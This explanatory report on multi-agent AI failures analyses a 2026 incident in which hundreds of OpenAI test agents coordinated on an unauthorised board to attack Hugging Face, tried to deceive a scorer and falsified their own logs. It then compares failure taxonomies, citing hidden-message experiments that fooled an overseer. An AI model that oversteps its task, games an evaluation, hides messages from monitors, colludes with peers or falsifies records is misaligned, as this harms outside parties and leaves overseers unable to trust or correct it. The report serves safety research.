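The models came from three companies, so this one case is enough to show that mixing models doesn't always stop a false belief from spreading. It can't show that mixing is useless, because that would require counting the false claims the agents rejected and comparing that count with a single-model team's.

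### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of them, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The most detailed public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with the records of about 1,300 runs.

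The trouble began because the test's designers had unintentionally included impossible tasks. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs in the test can't be exploited by the required method. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks noticed that other agents were at work and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would examine the record of each run and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive this scorer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

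Some agents aimed to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. On 11 July, after one agent had gained limited access to the company's systems, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Many of the runs stopped at the same moment early the next day, and the investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Why the agents joined

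Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each of the 100 could have several reasons, and the table shows the most relevant.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
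| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. Still, the ranking suggests that most agents joined because they thought the attack might help them pass the test, and that far fewer joined because another agent told them to.

Agents did influence one another in other ways. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to that coordinator. Agents also persuaded others to try experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might give the group useful information. One agent asked to do this had plenty of its budget left and hesitated, then decided that its own chances were already close to zero.

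Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Peers could also restrain each other. When one agent asked the board whether to email a real researcher for access to some data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

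### Whether any of the six modes fits

A cascade or a monoculture could explain the false belief about the scorer. Agents passed the belief on to newcomers, including the main coordinator. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, and they had access to the same paper, so many could have made the same mistake without hearing it from anyone.

Another false belief on the board didn't last. An agent thought it had found a pattern in when the agents' systems restarted, and predicted the next wave of restarts. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly rejected the supposed pattern. They couldn't test their belief about the scorer as easily, because an agent's run ended once it submitted an answer.

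Of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours, more than 90% soon joined the attack. This suggests conformity, but agents with the same model and the same goal might have made the same choice independently once they heard about the opportunity. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to give similar agents the same news without telling them what the others were doing.

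Communication between the agents sometimes broke down. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, and another announced a risky step but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. These failures hindered the agents, so the attack would probably have been worse if they had communicated better.

The mixed motives category doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well either. Reid and colleagues mention collusion under this heading, but in their main example two agents pursue conflicting targets and harm the company. In the attack, agents gave up their own chances of success to help one another, and the main conflict was between the group and the people in charge of it. None of the six modes describes this well, because the 2025 list concentrates on agents that are unreliable or poorly coordinated. OpenAI controlled every agent, so this was a governed setting,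 but nobody had intended the agents to form a system.

### What the incident can prove

Many of these agents were unsafe to begin with, so the attack is a poor example of safe agents forming an unsafe group. The agents typically found the board while looking for a way to cheat. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking for the test. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release.

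A single agent might still have broken into Hugging Face, since individual agents made the key discoveries. The board clearly added speed and numbers, because hundreds of agents could build on each discovery within hours. Wijk and colleagues also believe that the agents, in their wider effort to deceive the scorer, reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments required an agent to end its own run and leave the results for others. But the investigators had no access to the research model and couldn't test how far one agent would have got.

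The participation rate of more than 90% is also weak evidence about OpenAI's agents in general, because only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands launched used the board, and agents with impossible tasks were overrepresented among them.

There is better evidence that the board itself was not a fluke. OpenAI told the investigators that agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May. The company erased one on 6 July when it moved to a new system. Two days later, agents set up another, and about five hours after that a different agent, unaware of that board, started the main one. An organisation that runs many agents side by side should therefore expect some of them to find each other, at least when they have similar problems and a shared system where they can leave messages.

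### The investigators' own team of agents

Wijk and colleagues themselves used agents for the investigation, because many of the records ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Their GPT-5.6 Sol agents often managed large trees of other agents, and the work used about $400,000 in computing credits supplied by OpenAI.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made several serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described how an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the first description might have been too harsh, partly because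 other agents on the board had approved the submission.

These errors resemble the start of a cascade, with the investigators as the last check. The investigators tried to verify the agents' work by hand, but the reports were often too long and confusing, so they had to take much of it on trust. The team of analysis agents was also close to a monoculture. The agents all ran on one model, which had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were supposed to assess. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but they couldn't rule it out.

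The investigators judge that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But people couldn't have done the same work in six days, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller investigation. The account doesn't compare the team with a single agent, and it can't show how many errors remain, because the investigators could list only those they had caught.

Agents in the attack had learned to falsify entries in the logs of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contained such entries. The examples the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and more skilful changes would have been harder to spot. Logs are the main source of evidence about communication failures, so an organisation needs to keep them where its agents can't change them.

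### Getting better evidence

One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence. But the investigation left out much of what another company would need to know to prevent a repeat, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

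METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these researchers would, for example, look for specific training runs that rewarded the misbehaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

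Such investigations depend on companies' cooperation. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted records and invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that the report discloses any removals important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried a damaging report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

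## Expert classifications: how the six modes compare with other lists

None of the six modes fits the attack on Hugging Face well. Either the attack was unusual or the list has gaps. The list reflects expert judgement, and other experts have classified the same failures differently.

### How the authors chose the six

Reid and colleagues picked the failures they considered most important for an organisation that controls all its agents. They also wanted each mode to match the four settings and the testing methods in the rest of their 2025 report. They mention no systematic literature search and no scoring of candidates.

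A synthesis like this can bring together mechanisms that researchers have studied separately, give organisations names for them and suggest what to test. It can't show how often each failure occurs or that there are exactly six kinds. Choosing modes that matched the available tests may have favoured failures that are easy to measure. Cemri and colleagues instead derived their 14 types from the logs of finished runs.

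### What changed in 2026

In August 2026 Reid and colleagues regrouped the list, separating failures from risk factors, the conditions that make them likely. They also sorted systems into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as the 2025 report assumed.
- **Federated governance:** agents from several organisations work under common rules, such as the terms of an online marketplace.
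- **Open environments:** agents deal with strangers on the internet, and no central authority governs them.

Each tier includes the failures of the previous one and adds others. A company can move to a different tier without changing its own system. For example, if it built a customer-service agent to talk to people and a customer starts using an agent to write to it, the company's agent is now interacting with one that the company doesn't control.

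| 2025 list | Place in the 2026 framework |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Still a failure mode |
| Communication failures | Still a failure mode |
| Deficient theory of mind | Part of communication failures |
| Monoculture collapse | Risk factor for false consensus and cascades |
| Conformity bias | Risk factor for false consensus and cascades |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Risk factor, from the federated tier on, for overuse of shared resources, deceptive bargaining and collusion |
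| – | New: drift in shared understanding |
| – | New: leakage of private context |
| – | New: failures of attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation |

False consensus means that several agents agree on a wrong conclusion, whether through monoculture or conformity. Grouping the two causes together suits a manager who sees only the agreement and doesn't yet know its cause. But a monoculture can do harm without any consensus. Fifty copies of a billing agent, each serving different customers, could all misread the same new tax rule without agreeing on anything or passing anything to each other. Reid and colleagues mention such identical mistakes in their general discussion, but none of their failure modes for a single organisation quite covers them.

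Treating theory of mind gaps as communication failures also leaves out some errors. The new definition covers misunderstandings about what agents said, meant, did or withheld, but doesn't mention wrong predictions about what they will do. In the case of the unsold game consoles, the forecast arrived intact and both agents understood it, but the inventory agent misjudged what the pricing agent would do next.

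Mixed motives moved less far than the table suggests. Reid and colleagues now count a division or even a team as an "organisation", so a retailer's stock and finance departments could fall under federated governance. In one example, a single organisation gives its agents a daily allowance for an online service, and the agents use it up long before it resets. The advice for the federated tier is therefore worth reading even for a company that owns all its agents.

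Drift in shared understanding occurs when a group's terms, habits or records gradually stop matching the facts or what the owner wanted. Suppose support agents start marking complaints "resolved" once they have sent a reply. Other agents take the word to mean that the customer is satisfied, so the monthly report overstates how many customers were satisfied. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly checking important terms and facts against an outside source, and labelling the shared files that someone has verified.

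They write that drift, unlike a cascade, has no original error. But their main example of drift, the AI Village's mailing list, began with a fabrication by o3. They explain the case as a cascade that turned into drift, but an assessor would have trouble telling when the change happened. They also list gradual departure from a group's objective under communication failures, so this kind of drift appears in two places in the new framework.

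Context leakage occurs when an agent that works for several people reveals one person's information to another. Developers mostly train language models to talk to one user at a time, so the models don't reliably keep track of who may know what. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions.

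### A classification by incentives

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, start from the agents' goals and from whether people want the agents to cooperate. Their report, which has 44 authors, names three failure modes:

- **Miscoordination:** agents have the same goal but fail to act together.
- **Conflict:** agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them and worse for none.
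- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high.

By this definition, fishing agents that empty a lake are in conflict even if none of them is hostile.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. When an emergency vehicle approached, one moved right and the other left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal of letting the vehicle through. Making them more alike would have helped, whereas the usual advice for avoiding monoculture is to make agents more varied.

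The report adds seven risk factors, which can overlap:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't.
- **Network effects:** a small change in some agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or the choices of developers and users, favours harmful behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that react to one another create feedback loops. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million.
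- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would benefit everyone.
- **Emergent agency:** harmless agents combine into a group with new abilities or goals.
- **Multi-agent security:** a group of agents gives attackers new opportunities.

The table shows where the six modes fit best.

| 2025 mode | Closest match in Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Network effects, which include the spread of errors |
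| Communication failures | Miscoordination, often with information asymmetries |
| Monoculture collapse | Network effects, which include failures of similar agents |
| Conformity bias | No entry of its own; network effects come closest |
| Deficient theory of mind | Miscoordination |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Conflict, sometimes collusion |

Three of the six modes match a risk factor rather than a failure mode, because Hammond and colleagues treat incompetence separately from goals. Their classification is a poor fit for the five fraud detectors that shared a blind spot. The detectors had the same goal and agreed perfectly, so "miscoordination" is an odd name for their failure. The Hugging Face attack fits well under collusion, because Hammond and colleagues extend that term to agents that share a goal and cooperate in ways people don't want.

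They also expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but think conflict and collusion could get worse. If they are right, the 2025 list will become less balanced over time, because only one of its six modes is mainly about goals.

### Whether two assessors would choose the same mode

A classification is more useful if different people apply it in the same way. Cemri and colleagues measured this agreement for their 14 types, but Reid and colleagues give no such figure for the six modes. People could disagree about how to apply the six definitions. For example, duplicated work appears as a result of both communication failures and deficient theory of mind.

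An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows why it can be difficult to assign a failure to one mode. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as one for teenagers. After each rewrite, it answered ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The definitions would let one assessor call this a cascade, because each version builds on the mistakes in the last, and another call it a communication failure, because facts disappear as the text passes along.

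Assessors would probably agree more often if they answered a fixed set of questions and recorded every "yes":

1. Did several agents make the same mistake before seeing each other's work? (Monoculture)
2. Did an agent abandon its own answer to match its peers, without new evidence? (Conformity)
3. Did a message lose information or change meaning? (Communication)
4. Did an agent misjudge what another knew or would do? (Theory of mind)
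5. Did an agent build on another's mistake? (Cascade)
6. Would the agents' goals have conflicted even if nobody had made a mistake? (Mixed motives)

The rewritten articles would then count as both a communication failure and a cascade. The questions also show what an organisation has to record, such as each agent's first answer.

### Whether the modes need different remedies

Monoculture and conformity are worth separating because the remedy for one does little for the other. Hiding agents' answers from each other prevents conformity but doesn't remove a blind spot they share. Using a different model may remove the blind spot, but that model may still conform to the other agents. Reid and colleagues group both modes under false consensus but list remedies for each, so the grouping does little harm if investigators then identify which cause is present.

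Theory of mind gaps should also be a separate category. Even if a completed form had delivered the console forecast, the consoles would still have gone unsold, because the inventory agent needed to know about the planned price rise. Mixed motives need a different remedy, which is to change the agents' targets or the rules they work under.

Cascades and communication failures are harder to separate. Structured handoffs help with both, so an organisation could sensibly plan for the two together, although cascades also have some remedies of their own.

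### Failures missing from the six

Deception is the largest gap in the six modes. The 2025 report mentions that agents with mixed motives may withhold information, but it doesn't list deception as a separate mode. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model hid a message in ordinary text for another model to decode. GPT-4 got the message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. This kind of deception can't be classed as a communication failure, because the message arrives as intended.

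The 2026 follow-up adds deceptive bargaining and secret collusion, but only for agents that belong to different organisations. That limit looks doubtful, because the agents that tried to deceive a scorer during OpenAI's test all belonged to OpenAI.

The six modes also leave out delegated authority. Suppose a scheduling agent has no access to personnel files and asks the payroll agent for an employee's home address. The payroll agent has access, assumes someone approved the request, and sends the address. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy". The remedy is to check at each step whether the person behind the request has permission. None of the six modes would lead someone to that remedy, because the request was clear and the address was correct. Reid and colleagues now include this failure, along with worker agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped.

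Drift is a smaller omission, because Reid and colleagues already warned in 2025, under communication failures, that agents might gradually develop a shared language that people can't understand.

Other lists have some of the same additions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists five multi-agent risks: collusion, cascading failures, information leakage, emergent harmful behaviour and coordination failures. But that paper and both reports by Reid and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues, so a failure that appears on all four lists doesn't have four independent sources of support.

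According to Reid and colleagues' summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, finds that agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to step in when something goes wrong, and that interactions between agents add further risks. This is a reason to study groups of agents, but it isn't evidence for any particular way of classifying their failures.

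### One failure under four lists

Suppose a university needs an exam hall for 300 students. One hall's floor plan lists its capacity as "300 standing, 200 seated". Two agents running on the same model report that the hall is big enough. A third agent, running on a different model, correctly finds that it's too small, but changes its answer after seeing theirs. A booking agent then books the hall, and 100 students have no desk on the day of the exam.

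| List | Classification |
|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Monoculture collapse in the first two agents, conformity bias in the third, and a cascade when the booking agent accepts the result |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | False consensus, with monoculture and conformity bias as risk factors, followed by a cascade |
| Hammond and colleagues | Miscoordination at best, with network effects as a risk factor |
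| *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* | Cascading failure |

The 2025 labels are the most useful for choosing a repair because each corresponds to a different one. The university could replace one of the two matching models, hide the agents' first answers from each other, or have the booking agent check the number of seats. If the agents decided by majority vote, hiding their answers wouldn't be enough, because the vote would still favour the hall by two to one. But the disagreement would give staff a reason to review the plan.

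The university would first notice three matching answers, which "false consensus" describes better. The classification by incentives adds little here because all the agents had the same goal. It would be more useful if two departments' agents were competing for the hall.
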